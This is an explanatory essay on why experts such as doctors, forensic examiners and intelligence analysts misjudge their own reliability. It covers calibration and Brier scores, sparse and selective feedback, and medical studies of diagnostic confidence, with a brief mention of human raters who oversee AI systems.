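# Why experts misjudge their own reliability: sparse feedback, time pressure and rewards for confidence in medicine, forensics, intelligence and AI oversight

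## The claim, and how confidence and accuracy are measured

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy warrants. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people many questions, having them rate how sure they are of each answer, and comparing their stated confidence with the share of answers they get right. People are overconfident on many kinds of questions. Experts are too, and much of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people.

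Doctors, forensic examiners and intelligence analysts give people both an answer and a sense of how far to rely on it. The patients, courts and governments they advise usually cannot check the answer, so they rely on the expert's confidence. All three professions have made grave errors while sure they were right. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which it did not. In 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Pathologists still find serious diseases at autopsy that the treating doctors missed.

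One explanation is that experts misjudge their own reliability because of their working conditions rather than their character. Doctors, examiners and analysts seldom learn whether they were right, so their overconfidence goes uncorrected. Time pressure leaves them little chance to question a first answer. The people they serve also reward confidence with trust, status, money or promotion, which puts colleagues who admit doubt at a disadvantage. If this explanation is right, confidence should diverge from accuracy wherever all three conditions are present, mostly by being too high.

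The prediction can be tested because it is about the gap between confidence and accuracy. It would be weakened if people who work without feedback were well calibrated, or if people with quick feedback, ample time and no reason to boast were just as overconfident as everyone else. It is also useful outside the three professions, because some of the people who now rate the output of AI systems, approve what those systems do or judge whether new ones are safe to release may work under similar conditions.

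No single body of research makes the whole argument, which draws on laboratory psychology, studies of expertise, and separate literatures on diagnostic error, forensic science and intelligence, each written mostly for its own profession. Few studies compare these professions explicitly. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared physicians, intelligence analysts and some twenty other occupations. Stephen Marrin and Jonathan Clemente argued in the mid-2000s that intelligence agencies could improve their analysis by looking to medicine. The book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, comes closest to covering the whole subject, with chapters on forensic science, medicine and forecasting, but it is mainly about the scatter among judgements that ought to agree, which is a different fault from overconfidence.

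### Being wrong, and misjudging how likely one is to be wrong

A metacognitive failure is a failure to judge how reliable one's own judgement is. People can be wrong without one. A doctor who tells a patient there is a 60% chance of pneumonia may have judged well even if a scan then shows clear lungs, because about forty of every hundred patients given that estimate should turn out not to have pneumonia. A colleague who declares pneumonia certain on the strength of a guess has badly misjudged his own reliability, even if the guess turns out to be right.

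Famous disasters are therefore weak evidence about how well experts judge their own reliability. One wrong answer counts against a person's confidence only if that person claimed to be nearly certain, and even then we learn little about how often people that certain are wrong. To measure that, we need many judgements and the true answer to each.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how Kahneman assessed officer candidates for a psychological unit of the Israeli army in the 1950s, using field tests and interviews. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how they would do. He then learned from the officer school's statistics that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

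The story is one man's recollection, but it complicates the explanation that experts misjudge their reliability because they get little feedback. Kahneman received feedback as a statistic about a whole group of candidates, and it did not change his feeling that he understood the one in front of him. Evidently, someone can know their record without feeling any less sure about the next case.

Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation (thinking one did better than one actually did), overplacement (wrongly thinking one did better than others) and overprecision (being too sure that one's beliefs are correct). They find overprecision the most persistent. It also matters most for an expert's report. An analyst may think she is no better than her colleagues and still be far too sure of what she has written.

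### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their judgements that prove correct. To measure it, a researcher takes all the judgements the person made with, say, 90% confidence and counts how many were right. The person is well calibrated at that level if 90% were right, overconfident if only 70% were, and underconfident if 97% were. The count requires ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the person being tested.

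Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Exceptions include weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses, who all come close to perfect calibration. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites 1987 work by David Ronis and Frank Yates, who found that overconfidence varied with how researchers asked about confidence and with the type of judgement. General-knowledge questions produced a relatively large amount of overconfidence, so a figure from a quiz can't be assumed to hold in a hospital.

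The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, summarises the accuracy of a set of probability judgements in a single number. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Take a judge who always says 90% and is right 70% of the time. When the judge is right the gap is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. When the judge is wrong the gap is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The average is

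0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Now take someone who knows nothing about the matter and says 50% every time. The gap is always 0.5, and the score is again 0.25. On this measure, overconfidence has cancelled everything the judge knew. If the same judge, with the same knowledge and the same errors, had said 70%, the score would have been

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

There is a general rule behind these numbers. For a judge who is right with frequency *p* and always states confidence *c*, the expected score is

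*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

On the right-hand side, *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on how often the judge is right. The other term, (*c* − *p*)², measures miscalibration and is zero when stated confidence equals the true rate. For the judge who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 and the miscalibration term is 0.04. Because the gap between confidence and accuracy is squared, tripling it from 10 to 30 points raises the miscalibration term from 0.01 to 0.09.

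Good calibration doesn't prove skill, though. Imagine 100 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. One doctor gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill. He is perfectly calibrated, but his estimates don't help distinguish the ill from the healthy, and his Brier score is 0.25. A second doctor sorts the patients into two groups of fifty. She says "90%" for each patient in one group, where 45 are ill, and "10%" for each in the other, where 5 are. She is also perfectly calibrated, and she scores 0.09. A third doctor sorts the patients the same way but says "certainly ill" and "certainly healthy". He is overconfident and wrong about ten people, yet he scores 0.10, far better than the first doctor. A study that reports only calibration can therefore miss a lack of skill, and one that reports only Brier scores can miss overconfidence.

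Calibration is also hard to measure in practice because, outside research, few professionals put numbers on their confidence. Doctors say "probably" and examiners say "match". To plot a calibration curve, a researcher has to ask for probabilities in an experiment or translate words into numbers, and both methods add uncertainty.

### When experience becomes skill

Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began their joint article, but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders, nurses and other people whose intuition served them well. They concluded that the quality of experts' intuition depends on their working environment and on their chance to learn its regularities.

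The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. A newborn with a dangerous infection also gives signs, and Klein's colleagues found intensive care nurses who could identify such infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses could not say how. Kahneman and Klein call such settings high-validity environments and rate the validity of medicine and firefighting as "fairly high". Validity is near zero for long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices. A high-validity environment can still involve chance. Poker is an example, because good play reliably improves the odds even though any one hand may lose.

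To use valid cues, people must first learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein expect sufficiently talented people to develop real skill eventually if they have both valid cues and such feedback. People who lack either one still have intuitions that feel compelling.

The three-condition claim depends mostly on that last point. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell from the experience of making a judgement whether their intuition rests on skill or on a crude shortcut. Their confidence depends more on how consistent the information is than on how good it is. If three informants repeat the same rumour, an analyst's file is consistent but rests on one poor source. Redundant, flimsy evidence therefore tends to produce too much confidence, and Kahneman and Klein add that people then present such judgements too assertively and listeners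 believe them more than they should. They advise setting aside the feeling of confidence and asking about the environment and the judge's training in it.

Low validity alone can explain why experts make errors, but not why they are overconfident. Someone who has to predict a coin toss can say "50%" and be perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence needs a further cause, and Kahneman and Klein suggest luck as one possibility. Some people in an unpredictable field will succeed by chance and mistake their run of success for skill. Kahneman and Klein find many examples in the financial industry.

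Experts can also misjudge their reliability because they are skilled at some tasks in their job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. An auditor, for example, can be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Neither the professional nor the client can easily tell where the skill stops. Kahneman applies this to intelligence analysts, psychotherapists and people in finance. They may know a great deal about a particular conflict, patient or company, and ample feedback on their short-term judgements supports their confidence. They carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where feedback on their failures is late, sparse and ambiguous.

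Shanteau had published much of this earlier, in *Competence in experts* (1992). He wanted to explain why decision researchers kept finding that experts made flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts were better than novices at nearly everything. He argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists at experts in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. He made competence depend on five things: knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. He thought researchers had neglected the task. Kahneman and Klein report his classification of occupations as follows.

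| Evidence on experienced practitioners | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Genuine expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
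| Expertise in some activities and not in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau classed intelligence analysts as poor performers and physicians as mixed. Forensic examiners do not appear in the classification, and it is hard to say where they would belong. The task features that Shanteau linked to good performance included predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback and material that does not change during examination. Fingerprints, like soil samples, have this last feature, which should favour the examiner. But a soil judge can learn the right answer from a laboratory test, while an examiner whose evidence helps to convict a suspect may never learn whether the print was really the suspect's. Photo interpreters are among the good performers even though many of them work for intelligence agencies, which fits the idea that skill depends more on the task than on the profession.

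Shanteau sorted the occupations by how well people performed, not by how well they knew their own limits. The poor performers could in principle have been modest about their ability. The table supports the view that feedback and predictability matter for skill, but it bears on overconfidence only when combined with Kahneman and Klein's argument that people feel confident whether or not they have the skill.

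### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever at a very early stage. His forecasts invariably came true because he was giving his patients the disease. He felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast, believing that the tongue showed signs of typhoid, and he did not wash his hands between patients.

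Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, take the story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. It is an anecdote and serves only as an illustration. The physician had plentiful, clear feedback, and every case confirmed his judgment, so sparse feedback was not his problem. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist, coined the term "wicked" for learning environments in which feedback is missing, poor or misleading, and "kind" for those in which it is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, concluded that people in a wicked environment can learn to trust responses that are quite inaccurate. Experience then makes matters worse, because each case raises their confidence without improving their skill.

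The 2015 article traces the problem more exactly to differences between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, more cases may not help, because they carry the same distortion. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who hires people with high test scores. The manager never sees how the low scorers would have performed, so part of the evidence is missing. If the company also gives its recruits excellent mentors, the recruits do well partly because of the mentoring, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

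The idea goes back to Einhorn and Hogarth, who in 1978 tried to explain how people stay confident in judgements of little validity. Their central observation was that a judgement usually leads to an action, and the action determines which outcomes the judge sees. The judge therefore sees outcomes for only some decisions, which is called selective feedback.

A hypothetical case shows how strong the effect can be. A doctor sees 100 patients, 50 of whom have a certain illness, and treats those she believes are ill.

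| | Treated | Sent home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Healthy | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All 50 treated patients recover, 35 because the treatment works and 15 because they were never ill. The 15 ill patients she sent home get worse and go to another doctor, so she never hears about them. As far as she can tell, she has cured everyone she treated, and no one else has complained. But she was right about 70 of the 100 patients. If her experience has taught her to state every judgement as a certainty, her Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying "50%" for everyone.

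Suppose a second doctor sees the same 100 patients and tosses a coin to decide whether to treat each one. He treats 25 of the ill and 25 of the healthy, and all 50 recover. The 25 ill patients he sends home go elsewhere. His visible record is the same as the first doctor's, 50 treatments and 50 recoveries, although he was right only half the time. In this example, the visible record therefore carries no information about skill.

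The illusion has two causes, which need different remedies. The patients the doctor missed are absent from her record, but she could find them by telephoning everyone she sent home. The healthy patients she treated are recorded as successes, and she could identify them only with an independent test before treatment, not by following up. In real practice some missed patients do come back and some treatments fail, but Larrick and Feiler describe the same bias in ordinary medicine, where doctors often see a skewed subset of patients, those who return, and may misjudge how well their first treatments worked.

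Larrick and Feiler also cite more direct evidence that feedback affects confidence. People who get no feedback can hold highly inflated beliefs about their own performance, and the inflation shrinks when they expect immediate and accurate feedback, even before they have learned anything from the results. This suggests that feedback affects confidence both by informing people and by threatening to expose their errors. The second effect has as much to do with incentives as with learning.

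### Time pressure and rewards start with weaker support

The role of feedback is backed by a worked-out theory that the main authorities on both sides of an old dispute accept. Time pressure and rewards for confidence start with less support.

Kahneman and Klein treat good feedback as a condition of skill, but not freedom from time pressure. They discuss time pressure mainly as the setting in which fire commanders work, and the commanders usually decide well by thinking of a single plausible option and imagining how it would play out. But they also note that checking an intuition takes deliberate effort, and that people monitor themselves less well when another demanding task occupies them. Hurry might have a similar effect, though they do not claim this. Even if it does, the three-condition claim requires that hurried people make more mistakes while feeling as sure as before. If a doctor's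 accuracy falls from 80% to 65% in a crowded emergency department and she lowers her confidence to match, she is less accurate but no worse calibrated.

The evidence on rewards for confidence is even thinner. The experts whom Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that this may be partly because overconfidence put them at direct personal risk. People in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error appear to know where their competence ends. But because these professions combine clear feedback with consequences for error, they cannot show which of the two explains this awareness, and a penalty for being wrong is different from a reward for sounding sure. Larrick and Feiler add that confidence may help an expert to influence others, while people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their later performance.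 Clients who choose the most confident adviser will therefore often choose badly.

Advisers' motive to sound confident may make them surer than they should be, or it may only make them talk that way. An examiner who testifies to a certainty she privately doubts has judged her own reliability correctly but misreported it, and the transcript of her testimony would read the same if she believed what she said.

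## Doctors who seldom learn whether they were right

Doctors often don't find out whether their judgments were right. Medicine otherwise offers good conditions for learning, since its cues are fairly valid and a busy doctor sees thousands of patients. If the lack of feedback makes doctors overconfident, they should be better calibrated in the parts of medicine where they do get feedback, and giving them more should make their confidence better match their accuracy. Researchers have looked for both effects, though the experiments are small and hardly any involve real patients.

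### How a wrong diagnosis goes missing

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night, short of breath. The doctor on duty hears crackles in her lungs and diagnoses pneumonia, but she actually has heart failure. The doctor starts antibiotics, adds a drug to clear fluid in case the heart is involved, admits her to a ward and goes home at the end of the shift.

Two days later the ward team scans her heart and changes the diagnosis. The correction goes into her notes and into a letter to her family doctor, but nobody has the job of telling the emergency doctor, who will find out only by opening the woman's file. Some doctors do look. For *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (2024), Butler, Taft and colleagues interviewed 11 emergency clinicians in Utah. One called following patients out of curiosity "chart stalking". Another said that clinicians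 often hear nothing unless the patient is a "bounce back", someone who returns because the treatment failed.

Ambulance crews hand their patients over to hospital staff, which puts them a step further from learning whether they were right. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (Kästner, Lücker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 428 emergency medical staff in Germany. Nearly a third got no feedback on their work. Of the 321 who ever learned how their patients fared in hospital, 93% found out by asking hospital staff. British crews may do somewhat better. In *Prevalence, predictors and outcomes of self-reported feedback for EMS professionals*, a study of National Health Service ambulance staff, 215 of 299 participants had received some feedback in the previous 30 days, although people who volunteer for a study of feedback may be more likely to seek it out.

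Suppose that nobody scans the woman's heart. The fluid drug works, she gets better, and her doctor credits the antibiotics. One of the Utah clinicians said that they often treat "to cover in case it is pneumonia". That can be sensible, but when a patient has been treated for two diseases, or for one that would have cleared up by itself, the doctor can't learn from her recovery which diagnosis was right.

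Patients who get worse may not return either. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review that US medical boards commissioned from psychologists, Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023) point out that a patient may avoid a doctor because the doctor's error harmed them. This is selective feedback again, and the worst mistakes are among those the doctor is least likely to hear about. Another doctor may eventually make the right diagnosis, but has no routine way to tell the first. Rottman and colleagues cite a report that doctors often learn how their diagnoses turned out by running into a colleague, or from a malpractice subpoena.

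Trainees have supervisors, whose feedback can substitute for learning a case's outcome, but the outcome can also influence that feedback. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors in general practice assessed residents' reasoning in six ambiguous written cases, some of which ended well and some badly. They made slightly more points in their feedback when the outcome was bad (an average of 2.31, against 2.05 when it was good). Trainees who reason poorly in a case that happens to end well may therefore get slightly less feedback.

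A lack of feedback might keep doctors unaware of their errors, and it could also make them overconfident if they take hearing nothing more about a case as a sign that they were right. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) and *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) both suggest that clinicians tend to do this.

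### Autopsies and the errors they uncover

An autopsy can show what doctors missed, but few patients who die now have one. Rodrigues, de Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Agreement between clinical and anatomopathological diagnoses in pediatric intensive care*, cite US records in which the autopsy rate fell from 19.3% of deaths in 1972 to 8.5% in 2007. That figure includes violent or suspicious deaths investigated by coroners, so the rate for ordinary hospital deaths is probably lower. At their own hospital in Brazil, pathologists performed 136 autopsies in 2004 and 45 in 2014. Rodrigues and colleagues partly blame costs and religious objections, but mainly the belief that modern scans have made autopsies unnecessary.

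The error rate among autopsied patients is hard to generalise, because doctors tend to request an autopsy when a case has puzzled them. In the Brazilian study of children who died in intensive care, only 14% of the children had an autopsy. Of 31 autopsies, 11 revealed a missed diagnosis that might have changed the treatment and the outcome. A Swedish study that Rodrigues and colleagues cite largely avoided this problem, because 96% of hospital deaths were autopsied. It still found that doctors had been wrong about the cause of death in 30% of cases.

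Estimates of the harm to the whole population are extrapolations. Staal and colleagues cite a figure of 12 million US adults affected by diagnostic error each year. Hardeep Singh and colleagues arrived at it in 2014 from reviews of outpatient records for signs of trouble, such as unexpected return visits. They applied the resulting error rate, about 5%, to the adult population and thought that roughly half of the errors could cause harm. In 2023 David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated serious harm directly, at about 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year. They multiplied the number of Americans who develop each of several major diseases by published rates of missed diagnosis and of serious harm after a miss. Both methods depend on someone having noticed the original errors, so neither fully accounts for errors that go undetected.

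To measure overconfidence, though, we also need to know how sure the doctors were. Podbregar, Voga, Krivec and colleagues (2001) approximated this in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* by grading how certain each diagnosis had been from the medical records. They studied the 270 patients who died in one intensive care unit over two years, 126 of whom had an autopsy. The percentages below come from that study and its conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001).

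| Certainty before death | Autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis | Autopsy revealed a fatal but potentially treatable error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Doctors' certainty carried some information about whether the diagnosis was complete, so Podbregar and colleagues went too far in concluding that no level of certainty could predict what the autopsy would find. The percentages correspond to 35 of 58, 12 of 30 and 13 of 38 patients with a fully correct diagnosis, and chance alone would produce differences that large only about three times in a hundred. There were only twelve treatable errors, too few to show much either way about whether certainty predicted them.

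Even so, diagnoses made with "complete" certainty were fully correct only 60% of the time, which looks like heavy overconfidence. Some of that comes from the strict standard, since a diagnosis that was right about the main disease did not count as fully correct if the autopsy found a second active one. The researchers also inferred the doctors' certainty from the files afterwards, as the doctors had not stated it.

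### Pneumonia and rain

The best-known evidence that feedback matters sets doctors beside weather forecasters. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes the usual figures from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. When doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, about 15% of the patients had it. On the Brier score, those pneumonia judgements come out at

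0.15 × 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.81 = 0.69

That is far worse than the 0.25 for a constant "50%".

The medical half of the comparison comes from a 1981 study of real patients at an outpatient clinic, reprinted as Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. Its findings are more favorable to the doctors than the famous number. The doctors overestimated the chance of pneumonia, but they had learned a good deal about the disease. They responded to how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom predicted it, and they seemed to make correct use of the base rate, meaning how common pneumonia was among such patients.

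Clinicians made the same kind of error in a more recent survey. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* reports that the typical clinician gave a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray a 95% chance of having pneumonia, when the evidence supports 65% at most. Clinicians gave a healthy 45-year-old woman with no risk factors a 50% chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when the correct figure was below 10%.

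*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and found that weather forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities of rain, which meteorologists call "reliable".

Weather forecasters find out whether they were right more reliably than doctors do. A forecaster who says on Monday that there is a 30% chance of rain knows by Tuesday whether it rained. Forecasters get this feedback after every forecast, and their forecasts don't affect the rain. A doctor who decides that a patient doesn't have pneumonia may send her home and never find out if the diagnosis was wrong.

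Unfortunately for the argument, a lot else differs too, starting with base rates. Suppose that a certain pattern of symptoms appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. In a hospital ward where half the coughing patients have pneumonia, a patient with the pattern has a 90% chance of having it. In a clinic where only 3% do, the chance is

0.03 × 0.90 / (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 22%

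A doctor who learned on the ward what the pattern means, and then moved to the clinic, could say "90%" in good faith and be far too confident. These numbers are invented, and Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's finding about base rates is evidence against doctors failing to adjust so completely. But there is much more room to overestimate the chance of a rare disease than the chance of rain in a rainy town.

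Then there is the cost of a miss. Let *L* be the harm of leaving a case of pneumonia untreated and *C* the harm of giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. If *p* is the probability of pneumonia, treatment makes sense whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is to say whenever

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless prescription, the threshold for treatment is 10%. About nine in ten patients treated at that threshold will not have pneumonia, but treating them is still the right decision. A doctor can easily go from thinking "I should treat this as pneumonia" to thinking "this is pneumonia", and will then report a probability that partly reflects how bad a miss would be. The Utah clinicians described something like this. Many of them saw their main task as getting the patient to the right treatment and ward, with the diagnosis as a means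 to that end.

Weather forecasters also have more practice at estimating probabilities than most doctors, who have almost none. The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities across the country since 1965. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the research up to 1980, notes that forecasters typically have several years' experience of assessing probabilities.

A comparison within medicine removes some of these differences. Intensive care doctors who estimate whether a patient will survive usually learn the answer soon, and it is rarely ambiguous. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compared four types of physician on this task and found all four reasonably well calibrated. The more experienced ones did better overall, mainly because they were better at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die.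 So doctors can be well calibrated on a question whose answer they usually learn. This is better evidence than the weather forecasters provide, though predicting survival also differs from diagnosing a disease in its base rates and the consequences of error.

### Confidence that barely moves with difficulty

In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues tested 118 US general internists on four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages: history, physical examination, general tests and definitive tests. After each stage the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

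The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read those ratings as percentages, which is a rough conversion, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. Higher confidence was also associated with fewer requests for further tests, so the doctors who most needed a check may have been less inclined to ask for one.

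Researchers choose hard cases because people get them wrong, so Meyer and colleagues' result doesn't mean that internists are 58 points overconfident in an ordinary week. If a set of symptoms means disease A in 95 patients out of 100 and disease B in the other five, a doctor who sees it and says "A, 95%" is perfectly calibrated. But on a test built from only the five exceptions, the same doctor scores zero while feeling 95% sure, because the symptoms don't show which patients are exceptions.

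That objection has less force against Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, because they could compare doctors who got a case right with doctors who got the same case wrong. They gave 24 physicians, none of them endocrinologists, five simulated patients with hormonal disorders, chosen because they had caused the most errors in a pilot. The doctors misdiagnosed 52 of the 111 cases they completed. At least a quarter of the doctors diagnosed each disorder correctly, so the cases contained enough information to solve them. In one case, several of the doctors who got it wrong had overlooked a mass on the chest X-ray. Median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses. The researchers recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society devoted to improving diagnosis, so the participants presumably already worried about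 error.

Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which measured calibration. Confidence often failed to match accuracy, and calibration did not reliably improve with experience. Some studies found underconfidence rather than overconfidence, particularly among trainees. This could be because trainees hear about their mistakes more often than senior doctors do, but they are also less practised and perhaps more anxious, and the review can't separate these possible causes.

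### Experiments that supply the missing answer

If missing feedback causes overconfidence, giving people feedback should reduce it. Three randomised experiments from the Netherlands tested this, and their results at first seem to contradict one another.

In the earliest study, Nederhand and colleagues gave medical students and experienced doctors three written cases and told some of them the correct diagnosis after each. Everyone then diagnosed three new, unrelated cases. Those who had received the answers were better calibrated on the new cases.

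Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tried the same kind of feedback on harder material. They gave 69 first-year residents in general practice twelve cases, each with a different disease, and told half of them the correct diagnosis after every case. The residents got only 42% right overall, and calibration was no better in the group that received the answers. On cases they diagnosed correctly, residents with feedback were more underconfident than residents without it. Kuhn and colleagues made that comparison only after seeing the data, but it fits their explanation that repeated news of their mistakes made the residents more cautious about every case, including those they had got right.

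Their explanation also casts doubt on the earlier success. Nederhand's participants were nearly always correct because the cases were easy. Someone who learns from three cases that they are usually right can become better calibrated by giving every later case a high confidence rating, without considering each one individually. In both experiments, feedback may have taught people how often they were right on average, but not which diagnoses to doubt.

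Kuhn's study was also too small to show that feedback has no effect on overconfidence. On a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means certainty about diagnoses that are all wrong, the residents averaged 0.22 without feedback and 0.15 with it. Given the spread of the scores, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.17, which would remove most of their overconfidence, to a rise of 0.03.

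Staal and colleagues used X-rays instead of written cases. They randomly assigned 125 medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from the same five options each time. One group got no feedback, another learned only whether each answer was right, and the third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to spot it. Then everyone diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

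| Ten test X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 5.74 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| Confidence as a percentage, minus accuracy | +8 | −1 | −4 |

Both kinds of feedback removed the interns' mild overconfidence by improving their accuracy at reading X-rays rather than lowering their confidence. The interns who received feedback were about six percentage points more confident than the others, but their accuracy had risen by 16 to 19 points and overtaken their confidence. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns had become better judges of their own accuracy or merely more accurate.

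The main measure of calibration was how closely confidence tracked accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.05 in the group without feedback and 0.12 and 0.19 in the groups with it, so even the best group's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. The whole gain came from the easy X-rays. On the hard ones the figure was 0.01 or 0.02 in every group, but only two of the ten test images were hard, far too few to support a conclusion about hard X-rays.

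The two later experiments are compatible because feedback could teach the interns more than it could teach the residents. The interns saw the same five conditions repeatedly, so learning the answer on one X-ray helped with the next. The residents saw twelve different diseases, and learning that one patient had multiple sclerosis doesn't help diagnose the next patient's rash. Real practice includes both situations. A radiologist who reads chest X-rays all day is in roughly the interns' position, while a family doctor who sees a given rare disease once in ten years is in the residents'.

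Practice at judging one's own certainty doesn't reliably transfer to new tasks either. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in stating probabilities. People improved, but the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

### Sending real outcomes back to clinicians

The argument is about doctors who handle real cases for years without learning most of the answers, and none of these experiments reproduces that condition. The participants were students or doctors who went without feedback for about an hour, knew they were in a study, and could hurt nobody with their mistakes. Showing that missing feedback makes practising doctors overconfident would require giving them feedback on their real cases and seeing whether their confidence changed.

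A few recent projects have begun to restore this feedback. Butler and colleagues built a tool that finds a clinician's own pneumonia patients in the hospital's records and compares the emergency department diagnosis with the chest X-ray report and the diagnosis at discharge. Of the patients diagnosed with pneumonia in the emergency department, 65% had an X-ray report that supported the diagnosis, but only 26% still had it at discharge. The clinicians liked the tool, but while some trusted its figures at once, others were deeply sceptical. One said the result would suggest he or she was pretty poor at diagnosing pneumonia.

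The sceptics had a point, because the tool treats the discharge diagnosis as the truth, and the researchers themselves call it an imperfect standard. A doctor who wrote "possible pneumonia", began treatment and turned out to be wrong may not have misjudged anything. To correct someone's confidence, feedback needs a ground truth that they accept and a record of how sure they were at the time, and hospitals seldom have either.

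*Perceptions and Use of Automated Hospital Outcome Data by EMS Providers* reports a pilot that let ambulance crews look up what had happened to their patients. The crews felt that this improved their confidence and competence more than their knowledge. Higher confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too low before or accuracy rose with it. The pilot studied the crews' perceptions and their use of the data, and Butler and colleagues likewise studied reactions to their tool. Aiyer and colleagues say that researchers have not yet explored how feedback on real cases affects a clinician's later confidence.

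People may be able to judge their average accuracy without much feedback. In the German ambulance survey, Kästner and colleagues asked staff how often their suspected diagnosis agreed with the hospital's final one, and the typical answer was around 75%. An earlier analysis they cite, of more than 1,000 patients in Brandenburg, found that emergency physicians' diagnoses differed from the hospital's in just over 20% of cases. The two groups are not the same people, but the survey shows no sign of general overconfidence. The problem may lie in particular diagnoses. Among the Brandenburg patients whose main symptom was breathlessness, physicians who suspected pneumonia were right in only 17 of 53 cases.

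Overconfidence could also reduce the feedback doctors get. A doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test, telephone a patient or ask for an autopsy, and Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the decline of the autopsy largely to doctors' faith in their other methods. We would then find overconfident doctors with little feedback even if the lack of it had not inflated their confidence. Missing feedback and overconfidence probably each make the other worse.

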